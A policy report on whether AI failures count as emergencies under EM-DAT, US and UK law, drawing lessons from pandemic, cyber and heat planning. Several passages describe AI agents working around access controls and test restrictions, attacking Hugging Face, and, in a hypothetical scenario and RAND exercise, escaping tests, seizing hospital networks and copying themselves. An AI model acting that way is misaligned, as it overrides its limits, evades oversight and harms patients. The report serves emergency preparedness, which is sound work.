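| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US ground stop, November 2026 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Partly | Untested | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
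| Anthropic's three breaches, 2026 | Unknown | Untested | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Meta data exposure | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Adaptation is the only column in which AI cases score higher than all the older failures. They score only "partly" because the access controls and test restrictions that the agents worked around were in place before they started. No published account shows an agent changing its plans to defeat people trying to shut it down, which is the behavior that would worry an emergency planner most. Human hackers already do this, so the AI cases would no longer score highest on adaptation if the table included an attack by a determined criminal gang.

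The older failures were faster. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update did most of their damage within hours, while the attack on Hugging Face went on for about two and a half days. People had time to stop the Hugging Face attack but didn't know it was happening. This is a reason for planners to invest in detection, such as logs that can distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary visitor, before they build automatic cutoffs for failures that unfold in seconds.

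No AI incident comes close to the CrowdStrike outage as an example of a shared fault. About 700 agents misbehaved together at OpenAI, but they were in the same test and could exchange messages. That is different from hospitals in Leeds and Osaka finding on the same morning that their copies of one model have failed. The premise that copies of a model could fail together in many places may still be right, since CrowdStrike shows how it would happen, but the evidence so far comes from ordinary software.

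The "cause unclear" column covers two kinds of uncertainty. After the blackout and the ground stop, everyone knew something had gone wrong but not why. In the Medicare case and two of Anthropic's three, the victims didn't know anything had happened. A general emergency plan can cope with the first kind because it starts from the visible damage. It can't do much about an unseen intruder, so governments need someone to report it. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), the committee's chair asked ministers in September which reporting rules apply to such incidents and whether they are adequate.

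### Whether any AI case counts as a disaster

EM-DAT, an international disaster database kept by a research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium, has simple entry thresholds. An event qualifies if it meets at least one of them:

- ten or more people are dead or missing;
- 100 or more people are injured, homeless or in need of immediate help;
- a government declares a state of emergency;
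- a government calls for international assistance.

None of the 2026 AI incidents in the table meets any of these thresholds on the published evidence. Nobody is known to have died or needed rescue. Australia set up a task force and India issued an advisory rated "critical", but neither is a state of emergency. Human attackers caused the MediSecure breach, and even its 12.9 million victims wouldn't count as affected under these thresholds, because they didn't need food, shelter or medical care as a result.

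The 2003 blackout easily qualifies as a disaster under EM-DAT's criteria. New York State and Ontario declared emergencies, and the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. The CrowdStrike outage is a borderline case because the city of Portland, Oregon, declared an emergency over it but no national government did. NotPetya might not qualify at all, despite its $10 billion cost, because EM-DAT has no threshold for financial losses. But a cyberattack can still qualify if a government declares an emergency, as Costa Rica did nationally in 2022 after criminals locked the computers of several ministries.

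The wider record of AI incidents also consists largely of other kinds of harm. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combines 9,705 media articles from three collections of AI incidents and describes the consequences of failure mainly as legal exposure, damaged reputations and financial losses. Several articles may cover the same event, and journalists choose what to report, so the collection can't show how often AI fails. Families have also sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. EM-DAT records single events, so it would not group these separate deaths as one disaster.

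Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the strongest candidate for an AI disaster, but they count only if "AI" is defined broadly. The airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after an automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. Both crashes easily pass the ten-death threshold, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists them. However, the system followed fixed rules, relied on a single faulty sensor reading and had not learned from data, so it was not AI in the sense most people now use. Emergency services treated both events as air crashes, and investigators and regulators then grounded the whole fleet because every aircraft had the same system. Defenders of existing categories would want roughly the same response to an accident with a modern AI model.

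EM-DAT records only past events, and AI agents are quickly becoming more capable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He knows such systems well because his company builds them, but he had no comparable event on which to base his forecast. If he is right, hospitals and water companies would lose services they depend on, and governments would probably declare emergencies within a day. EM-DAT would then record the event because of its effects, as it does any other disaster.

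## Whether current laws and plans would hold in an AI emergency

Most emergency laws define an emergency by its effects, as the disaster database EM-DAT does. The main exception is in the United States, where the declaration that releases the most federal money depends partly on the cause of the damage, so an AI failure that disrupted hospitals in several states might not qualify. British law easily covers such an event, but ministers have no ready-made power to make an AI company withdraw a model.

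### Major disasters and emergencies in American law

The Stafford Act lets the president declare either a "major disaster" or an "emergency". GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* defines a major disaster as "any natural catastrophe", such as a hurricane, an earthquake or a drought, or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". The president must also decide that the damage is "of sufficient severity and magnitude" to warrant federal help on top of what states, local governments and relief organisations can provide.

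The definition of an emergency doesn't mention causes. It covers "any occasion or instance" for which the president decides that "Federal assistance is needed to supplement State and local efforts and capabilities" to save lives, protect people and their property, or "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe".

If an AI controller caused an explosion at a chemical plant, the president could declare a major disaster, because explosions qualify regardless of cause. If AI agents froze the computers of 50 hospitals, a major disaster declaration would be hard to justify, because there would be no fire, flood or explosion, and a software failure is hard to classify as a natural catastrophe. The president could still declare an emergency.

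The gap dates from 1988. Until then, the definitions of "major disaster" and "emergency" each had a list of hazards ending with "or other catastrophe", which was broad enough to include a computer failure. Congress removed those words from the major disaster definition and replaced the emergency list with today's open wording.

Presidents have since stretched "natural catastrophe" to cover a disease, but not pollution. In 2020 President Trump approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19 in every state. Michigan's governor requested one in January 2016, after lead contaminated Flint's drinking water. The Obama administration refused because the contamination was neither a natural catastrophe nor a fire, flood or explosion, and declared an emergency instead. New York also received an emergency declaration after the 2003 blackout. An AI failure looks more like the Flint contamination or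 the blackout than like a disease outbreak.

According to FEMA's *Stafford Act* training page, an emergency declaration brings more limited federal help than a major disaster declaration. It mainly pays for urgent work such as shelters, generators and temporary medical care. The law caps spending on a single emergency at $5 million unless the president authorises more and reports it to Congress. A major disaster declaration can also pay for rebuilding public facilities, grants to households, unemployment benefits and crisis counselling. If an AI failure led only to an emergency declaration, a public hospital might therefore get help to run a temporary clinic but not to replace its computer network. A for-profit hospital would be worse off, because the Act's definitions of facilities cover only public and nonprofit ones.

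### The British definition

In Britain, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency as, among other things, "an event or situation which threatens serious damage to human welfare". The event must involve or potentially cause at least one of eight kinds of harm:

- death;
- illness or injury;
- homelessness;
- damage to property;
- disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel;
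- disruption to communications;
- disruption to transport;
- disruption to "services relating to health".

Serious threats to the environment also count, as do war and terrorism that threaten national security. Bolton Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 short guide* explains that the definition focuses on consequences. The Act replaced a 1920 law that protected the essentials of life but didn't clearly cover terrorism or environmental damage. The official notes on *Section 1* give epidemics, terrorist attacks, chemical contamination and disrupted fuel supplies as possible examples.

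Part 1 of the Act, on local planning, applies this definition to threats to any place in the United Kingdom. Part 2, on emergency powers, applies it only to threats to at least a whole region or one of the four nations. In both parts, the event may happen abroad, so an AI system running in a Virginia data centre could cause an emergency in the UK.

The table applies these definitions to six possible AI events. It assumes that the first four do enough harm to overwhelm local services.

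| Event | US major disaster | US emergency | UK emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller causes an explosion at a chemical works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI system opens a dam's gates and floods a town | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI failure cuts off a city's electricity in mild weather | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| AI agents disrupt hospital networks | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent has copied itself to unknown computers but has done no damage | No | Possibly, to avert a catastrophe | Possibly, if it threatens serious damage |
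| AI agent downloads health statistics | No | No | No |

An escaped agent is the hardest case because officials would have to judge a threat before anyone was hurt. In Britain, a minister can remove this doubt for planning purposes. Under Part 1 of the Civil Contingencies Act, the minister can order that a whole class of event counts as an emergency, if both houses of Parliament approve. Such an order could make councils and hospitals plan for AI loss of control without a new Act. It would not extend to the emergency powers in Part 2, where ministers can only change the list of supplies and services whose disruption counts.

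### Five days without hospital networks

Suppose AI agents escape from a developer's test and get into hospital networks in several regions. They change passwords to keep their access, and doctors can no longer open patient records, scans or blood results. The disruption lasts five days, and for the first two, officials disagree about whether a faulty update, a criminal gang or an AI system caused it.

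On Monday, the hospitals' night staff are the first to notice the problem. They probably don't suspect AI, since the first signs of an AI emergency would look much like an ordinary outage or security failure, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*. Hospital managers switch to paper records, postpone operations and ask for ambulances to go elsewhere, all of which they can do without special powers.

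In the United States, state health officials help hospitals share patients, and a governor can declare a state emergency. The federal health department leads on medical services, CISA offers technical help, and the FBI investigates. In England, hospital trusts and NHS England, which oversees the health service, are already legally required to plan how to keep their services running. The health department leads the government's response because health is the disrupted sector.

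The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helps with the computers. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, the NCSC classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 annual review as nationally significant. That is about four a week, so one more might not stand out at first. Nobody in either country can sensibly order a model's withdrawal on Monday, because nobody knows that a model is involved.

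These roles may be less clear in practice. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. The National Audit Office later found that the health department had a plan but had not tested it locally, and that it wasn't immediately clear who should lead. A rehearsal might have made that clearer, but a new AI category would not have, because WannaCry was an ordinary cyberattack.

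If hospitals are short of staff and officials still disagree about the cause, American governors can ask for federal help, and the president can declare an emergency before the disagreement is resolved. FEMA then coordinates supplies and support for the states. If the health secretary also declares a public health emergency, the government can waive some rules of Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, so that hospitals can treat patients in temporary buildings.

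British ministers would probably meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee. They could make emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if the need were urgent and existing law were not enough. They would have little reason to do so on Tuesday, because the health service can already move patients and redeploy staff.

The investigation is harder. Officials in both countries can ask AI companies to check whether their agents are responsible, but the companies might not know. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even after it had contacted the victim. Britain's Act lets ministers require information from the organisations it lists, which include councils, police forces, hospitals, power companies, phone networks and railways, but not AI developers or cloud companies. The police in either country could seek a court order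 for a company's logs, but they would first need to know which company to ask. Nobody can order a withdrawal until that company is identified, either.

On Wednesday a developer recognises its agents in its logs and tells the authorities. The developer would probably stop them voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it revoked stolen credentials. But if it wanted another day to investigate, because shutting down the model would also cut off thousands of paying customers, somebody would have a reason to overrule it.

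No federal official in the United States has a clear, general power to order the shutdown of an AI system in an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect software from their own networks, but it can't give that order to a private hospital or an AI developer. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, but a general-purpose model that breaks into hospital networks isn't a medical device. The president might try the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interests of national defence, or the Justice Department might ask a court for an injunction. The company could challenge either move, and the dispute might last longer than the emergency.

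In theory, Britain has a clearer legal route. Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including letting ministers issue orders and making it an offence to disobey them. Ministers could order the developer to withdraw the model. But if the developer is in California, they might only be able to make it block British customers. The agents would keep running on American computers and could still reach British hospitals. To stop them, ministers would need the developer's cooperation or help from the US government, which may lack the power to order a withdrawal. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, nobody could withdraw it.

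On Thursday and Friday, hospitals rebuild their systems. Managers decide when to reconnect them, with advice from CISA or the NCSC, but they need a way to tell whether every copy of the agents is gone, a problem Gruetzemacher left open. Hospitals could lose their records again if they reconnect too early, but waiting too long delays cancer treatment. The American hospitals would also have to pay for most of the new equipment themselves, whereas a major disaster declaration could have helped a public hospital replace the same servers after a flood.

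Patients would be treated mainly under existing plans throughout the five days. The most serious gaps are in finding the responsible developer and making it act.

### What officials did in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on a more extreme version of this problem. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each session, 11 to 14 people played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, where cabinet-level officials prepare advice for the president. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

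In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit water and power systems, drones, robots and self-driving vehicles. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused nationwide disruption, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

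The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly prepare to confront China while asking for its close cooperation.

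This weakens the argument that responders can act without knowing the cause. Nurses and hospital managers can switch to paper records whatever has happened to the computers, but a president deciding whether another country has attacked the United States can't ignore the cause. In the hospital scenario, the two days of dispute would cause more problems in Washington than on the wards, particularly if some officials suspected a hostile state.

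The players looked for steps that would make sense in every case. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. When they couldn't find out, they leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

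All four groups doubted that the government could shut down the affected systems on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, who would switch them off or what the economic damage would be. They turned to the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors to identify infrastructure to protect, but it was too broad to show what to unplug first. Some suggested building physical switches into machines, since a compromised system might ignore a command to turn itself off. Others worried that giving the government the power to switch off so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

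Only two groups discussed the public's response in detail. In the first half of the exercise, they mainly wanted to prevent panic. Once they knew about the AI agents, they agreed that the government needed a message for the public but disagreed about what it should ask people to do. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that people might smash equipment the country needed to recover. One group also noted that the agents might have compromised the phone networks, which would make any message hard to deliver.

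A hospital emergency would need less dramatic advice. On Tuesday, officials could tell patients which emergency departments were open and ask them to bring their medicines, without naming a cause. Guessing the cause would be riskier. In November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary publicly voiced suspicion that superintelligence was behind outages that had ordinary causes, and a similar guess during the hospital emergency could make people distrust medical equipment that still worked. But if officials knew that the agents were spreading through home devices, they would have to give advice that depends on the cause, by telling people to disconnect those devices.

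RAND's exercises are better evidence about what officials don't know than about how an AI system would behave. RAND deliberately chose an extreme loss-of-control scenario, and the players had no real networks to shut down or staff to consult. They had only two hours and no preparation, so they may have missed plans that their own agencies have. Still, players in all four groups doubted that a targeted shutdown was possible. In a real emergency, officials would need to know who could carry one out.

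### What the studies of government powers found

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early assessment of the US government's readiness for three hypothetical emergencies: a powerful AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, the paper examines how the government could detect the threat, what it could do and what was missing.

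In the loss-of-control scenario, an AI company uses a new model to speed up its own research, and the model soon becomes good at hacking and deception. Safety staff fear that it could copy itself to a remote data centre. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A normal emergency plan would not help at this point, because no hospital or power station has failed yet.

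Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended ways to detect trouble early. Officials would regularly interview AI company staff, run a hotline with trained experts and place auditors inside the companies, much as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. The government would also set up an AI emergency unit, clarify each agency's responsibilities, write plans with clear triggers and hold regular drills. Wasil and colleagues noted that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of how ready the country is for disasters, did not include AI risks.

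Some of this has changed since 2024. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for companies to voluntarily share information about AI cyber incidents. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to existing incident response. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If this law covered the developer in the hospital scenario, the developer would have to report quickly once it recognised its agents on Wednesday, but the law would not help it recognise them sooner.

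The AI incidents of 2026 have also made parts of the study's story less speculative, though not its most severe version.

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published a similar assessment of Britain, *Preparing for AI security incidents*. It concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted in Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). The government relied heavily on AI companies' voluntary commitments, which CLTR considered fragile.

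Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials might pull legal levers in an emergency and find them "not really attached to anything". He thought they might need to act within hours and criticised relying on laws that were 20 or 50 years old. The Civil Contingencies Act was 20 years old at the time.

The report made 34 proposals, many of them for an AI bill that the government had promised but not published. The proposals included powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises with them. CLTR based its framework on Britain's strategy for biological threats, which covers how to anticipate, prevent, prepare for and respond to them.

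Shaffer Shane presented this as an alternative to heavy regulation of the models. He assumed that companies would release more dangerous models than he would like, and asked how the country should prepare. His proposals would help most on Wednesday in the hospital scenario, when officials know which developer to call but can't easily make it act. They would also reduce Tuesday's delay if ministers could require every major developer to search its logs at once.

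### The British government's reply

The government says it is already preparing. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked how departments coordinated their plans for AI loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in March that the AI Security Institute was researching the problem and that a related project would provide up to £27 million for research on keeping AI under control. He added that the government would legislate where it found serious gaps. He didn't name a body that would coordinate the response or a power it would use.

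The government gave a longer answer on 12 October, after the breach of Australia's Medicare portal became public. Narayan thought a similar attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures the same day. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that they included work by the NCSC and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law to protect essential services, including hospitals.

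Some of the practical work had already begun. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a monitoring service had helped cut the average time for fixing weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight. Officials had also used advanced AI models to find more than 400 software flaws, which they then fixed. Work like this could stop agents from getting into a hospital. The Trump administration had blocked foreign testers' access to leading American models, but the AI Security Institute had since resumed testing them. The interruption shows how much Britain depends on another government to understand these models.

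Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The proposed duty to report incidents might apply only to hospitals and other victims. If so, the victims in the hospital scenario would report a computer failure without knowing its cause, and the developer that knew the cause would have no duty to disclose it.

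A few days later, the government went further and proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), a critical article in the online magazine UnHerd. The clause would address part of Polo's complaint, because inspectors could look for problems before an emergency. It may be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in Britain, although most large developers would not want to lose their British customers.

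Members of the House of Lords have proposed other changes. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko wants to give the AI Security Institute legal powers. Lord Birt wants a single cyber regulator that could recommend extending the rules to new sectors, because the bill covers only 12. The government has rejected a single regulator.

Defenders of the present system can reply that its general powers are broader than CLTR suggests. The Civil Contingencies Act mentions neither AI nor pandemics, but its list of harms covers both. Emergency regulations could include nearly all the powers CLTR wants, at least within the United Kingdom. A general law also doesn't require Parliament to predict the next failure, whereas an AI law written in 2025 might not have covered the kind of incident that happened in 2026.

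That reply is convincing on what ministers could legally do, but less so on how quickly they could do it. Part 2 has been available for about two decades, and the government didn't use it even for COVID-19. It relied instead on public health law and the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in under a week. Ministers can make emergency regulations faster than that, but officials still have to draft them, decide which companies they apply to and work out what a company must do to comply. If officials started that work only when the developer called on Wednesday, the hospitals might have their records back before the order was ready.

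## Whether giving a hazard its own category has improved preparedness

Officials could draft an emergency order for AI companies in advance if somebody gave them the job. Supporters of a new category hope it would get such work done by putting someone in charge and giving them a budget. Similar measures for other hazards have had mixed results. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its most serious emergency risk for almost 15 years and was still badly prepared for COVID-19. The United States created a special declaration for cyber incidents in 2021 and has apparently never used it. No American heatwave is known to have received a major disaster declaration, but France had far fewer heat deaths than expected in 2006, two years after it introduced a national heatwave plan.

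### How Britain prepared for influenza and got COVID-19

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. A reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. The health department was responsible for the risk, and the government had a 2011 pandemic strategy and a stockpile of protective equipment. Influenza therefore met levels two and three of official recognition, with a scored scenario, a plan and a lead department.

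Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The national risk assessment had only two scenarios for new infectious diseases. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill, while an outbreak of any other new disease would kill 200 people and harm 2,000 more. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, far more than in the smaller scenario and far fewer than in the larger one.

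Officials had based the smaller scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus that killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it implied that only influenza would spread widely enough to cause a pandemic. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already caused serious outbreaks, so she thinks the government could have foreseen a larger one.

The risk assessments also repeatedly said that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The government couldn't produce the plan when the inquiry asked for it, and it may never have existed. The inquiry received only interim plans from two health agencies, one of them for internal use.

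Because British planners focused on influenza, they assumed that a pandemic would make huge numbers of people ill. They therefore concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping the spread. At the start of 2020, Britain had no system that it could quickly expand to test, trace and isolate people. After 38 people died of MERS in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests sooner in an outbreak. It approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020.

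The influenza work was still useful. Officials had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic and adapted it into the Coronavirus Act 2020, which helps explain how Parliament passed it so quickly. Britain might have done even worse without an influenza entry in the register.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. Her staff didn't have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios, so they used one to identify what responders would need and expected to adapt it. But a scenario affects which needs planners notice. Planners had little reason to build a mass testing system for a disease they didn't expect to contain.

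The government has since broadened its approach. Its 2022 risk assessment used more general pandemic scenarios. In an update on its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) said that the health department was writing a plan for all respiratory diseases, which it would then adapt to diseases that spread in other ways. The Cabinet Office now shares the lead on risks that could disrupt the whole country, and has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when it should take charge. It is also developing a trial method with the Royal Academy of Engineering for testing what responders can do against a wider range of scenarios.

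An AI entry in the risk register could repeat either of the earlier mistakes. If its only scenario were an AI system escaping human control, hospitals might prepare for an outside system breaking in and overlook a fault in the model that sorts their patients. If officials based the worst case on the AI incidents of 2026, as their predecessors based theirs on SARS, they might prepare for little more than the theft of statistics.

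### COVID-19 declarations under an unchanged law

The United States issued major disaster declarations for COVID-19 without creating a new legal category, although the Stafford Act's examples of major disasters don't include diseases. New York received one on 20 March 2020, and by 11 April every state had one. The declarations helped pay for emergency medical care, and in August President Trump made up to $44 billion of disaster money available to people who had lost wages.

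*Defining Disaster*, a policy memo on heat and wildfire smoke by Hayden, Bassett and colleagues, cites COVID-19 as evidence that the Act's list is only illustrative. Defenders of the existing categories can use the same example, because COVID-19 reached level four (the release of emergency powers or money) under a general law.

The example is less reassuring for AI because the decision depended heavily on the president. The Obama administration had refused such a declaration for Flint's water under the same wording. COVID-19 also affected every state, so no governor had to argue that their state's emergency was special. An AI failure that closed 50 hospitals would be much smaller.

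### A cyber declaration that nobody appears to have used

By 2021 the United States already had lead agencies and a national plan for cyber incidents, but no dedicated emergency money. That November, Congress passed the Cyber Response and Recovery Act as part of a large infrastructure law. The act added a formal declaration for such incidents and a fund. According to *Senate Report 117-257*, the fund was meant to directly support public and private organisations recovering from significant attacks and breaches.

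The Congressional Research Service's *The Change Healthcare Cyberattack and Response Considerations for Policymakers* (2024) explains why cyber incidents got separate arrangements. A cyber incident develops over time, without the one obvious starting event of a physical disaster, and its later effects may be more serious than the initial breach. Many AI failures would have the same features.

The U.S. Code defines a significant incident by demonstrable harm to interests such as the economy or public health, much as President Obama's 2016 directive does. The Code's definition excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. It also covers groups of related incidents, so officials could treat failures at many hospitals as one case.

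Federal law generally defines an incident as something that endangers information or computers "without lawful authority", or that breaks a law or security policy. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital network would easily meet this definition, but a dispatch model that misdirects ambulances probably would not, because the ambulance service had authorised it to choose their destinations.

The Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the National Cyber Director before making a declaration and can't delegate the decision. The secretary can make the declaration before an incident happens if it is imminent, and must publish it within 72 hours without naming the affected companies.

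The fund can pay for malware analysis, searches for intruders, temporary technical staff, and new hardware and software. Private organisations are eligible, so a for-profit hospital attacked by AI agents could ask for new servers, which it would struggle to get under the Stafford Act.

The amounts are small, however. The U.S. Code authorises $20 million a year until September 2028, and the powers expire that November. The White House (2026) budget shows $80 million in the fund at the end of September 2025, equal to four annual payments, which suggests that nobody had spent anything. Officials expected to commit $20 million in the following year. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund*, a page that tracks federal spending controls, shows that the White House budget office had locked the first payment until Homeland Security submitted a final plan for running the fund, which is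 one reason for the slow start.

A major test came in February 2024, when criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes payments between pharmacies and insurers. Patients across the country couldn't use their insurance to buy medicines, and pharmacies ran short of cash. The company's owner paid a ransom of about $22 million and expected total costs of more than $1.5 billion. Two months later, Homeland Security had not published any declarations of a significant incident, according to the Congressional Research Service. The untouched fund suggests that none followed before October 2025, even after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

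A declaration might not have helped patients much anyway. The Congressional Research Service says the fund covers technical work but not an incident's real-world consequences. The health department offered more relevant help, including early payments and help for health providers that had to switch to another payment processor. An AI fund with the same limits could pay to repair a hospital's computers but not for the extra nurses the hospital needed in the meantime.

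The wider cyber category has done more than the significant-incident declaration. It gave the United States a permanent agency, CISA, with a budget of nearly $3 billion in 2024, as well as a severity scale and regular national exercises. Companies can get CISA's advice during an incident even if nobody has declared it significant.

That attention can be too narrow. After the outages of November 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the focus on software weaknesses found with AI might have overshadowed the need to withstand technical failures of every kind (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

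### Why extreme heat has not counted as a major disaster

According to CBS News, governors have asked for a major disaster declaration over extreme heat at least three times: Missouri in 1980, Illinois in 1995 and California in 2022. Presidents refused all three requests. The Illinois request followed a heatwave that killed more than 700 people in Chicago. FEMA said the heatwave lacked the "severity and magnitude" of a major disaster, according to Inside Climate News' *Weeks After a Heat Wave Baked the US, Democrats Push to Declare*.

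Hayden and colleagues mainly blame the way FEMA measures disasters, which works well for broken roads and flooded buildings but leaves out most of the harm that heat does to health. FEMA already puts a money value on deaths in its National Risk Index, which compares hazards across the country. In 2022 that value was $11.6 million per death. At that rate, the Chicago deaths would count as more than $8 billion of damage, but FEMA doesn't use this value to decide on declarations.

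The federal government also lacks a clear job in a heatwave. After a hurricane, it can clear debris and help rebuild a school. In a heatwave, people need cool shelters, extra medical staff and someone to check on elderly neighbours. Hayden and colleagues suggest small, fast grants for this work, modelled on federal grants for fighting wildfires.

In June 2024, a coalition of environmental, labour and health groups petitioned FEMA to add extreme heat and wildfire smoke to its regulatory definition of a major disaster, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *FEMA Urged to Fund Disaster Response for Extreme Heat, Wildfire Smoke* (2024). They hoped the change would release money for cooling centres, air filters and community solar power. Some Democrats in Congress have proposed adding heat to the Stafford Act itself.

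Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA under President Biden, thought the law did not need to change. She told Congress in 2023 that governors could already request a declaration if a heatwave exceeded their capacity to respond. Hayden and colleagues think naming heat in the law would still make the intention clear. But by December 2025, every formal state request for a heat declaration had failed, according to the environmental group NRDC (2025).

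The comparison with COVID-19 suggests that the law's wording was not the main obstacle. Diseases were also missing from the list, and heat is at least as easy to call a "natural catastrophe" as a disease is. Adding heat to the list might make a refusal more embarrassing, but FEMA would still need a way to show that deaths and illness amounted to a disaster.

AI failures could have the same problem. If a faulty hospital model delayed treatment for thousands of people, the buildings would be undamaged, and the deaths might appear only in statistics months later. Officials might also fail to see that separate failures had one cause. According to Hayden and colleagues, officials treated the Californian wildfires that broke out under a single mass of hot air in 2022 as individual events, although they had counted a series of tornadoes in Kentucky in 2021 as one disaster. They might likewise record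 failures of the same model at ten hospital groups as ten small incidents.

A hazard can get useful recognition without a special disaster declaration, as heatwaves did in France. About 15,000 people died there in the heatwave of August 2003. The following year, the government introduced a national plan with local temperature thresholds for alerts. Town halls keep lists of isolated elderly people so that staff can check on them, and care homes must have a cool room.

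During a heatwave in July 2006, about 2,000 more people died than usual. The epidemiologist Anne Fouillet and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been about 6,400 if people had been as vulnerable as before. Memories of 2003 probably made the public more careful as well, so the plan doesn't explain the whole difference. The lower death toll is still the best evidence from these three hazards that a separate category can save lives. People planning for AI failures would find the heat plan harder to copy, because they have no equivalent of a thermometer or a three-day weather forecast.

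### When a category helps and when it misleads

The table shows how much recognition each hazard had received at each of the four levels.

| Level | Pandemic influenza in Britain, before COVID-19 | Cyber incidents in the United States | Extreme heat in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. International hazard list | No standard list yet | Yes, with seven entries | Yes |
| 2. National risk assessment | Yes, as the top risk | Yes | Partly, through FEMA's risk index |
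| 3. Plan and lead agency | Yes, under the health department | Yes, with CISA and the FBI | Mostly in states and cities |
| 4. Legal trigger | Only through general laws | Yes, but apparently unused | Possible under general law, but refused |

More recognition did not reliably mean better preparation. Cyber incidents have reached all four levels, but the special declaration at the top level has added little so far. France's heat plan, mainly a level-three measure, worked because specific people had specific tasks when the temperature crossed a threshold. CISA is also useful between emergencies because its permanent staff don't need to wait for a declaration.

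Influenza also had a responsible department and funding, so those alone do not ensure preparedness. The health department prepared for the disease in its scenario, and the government assumed that the same preparations would work for other diseases. A category is most likely to mislead planners when they assume that everything in it resembles one example.

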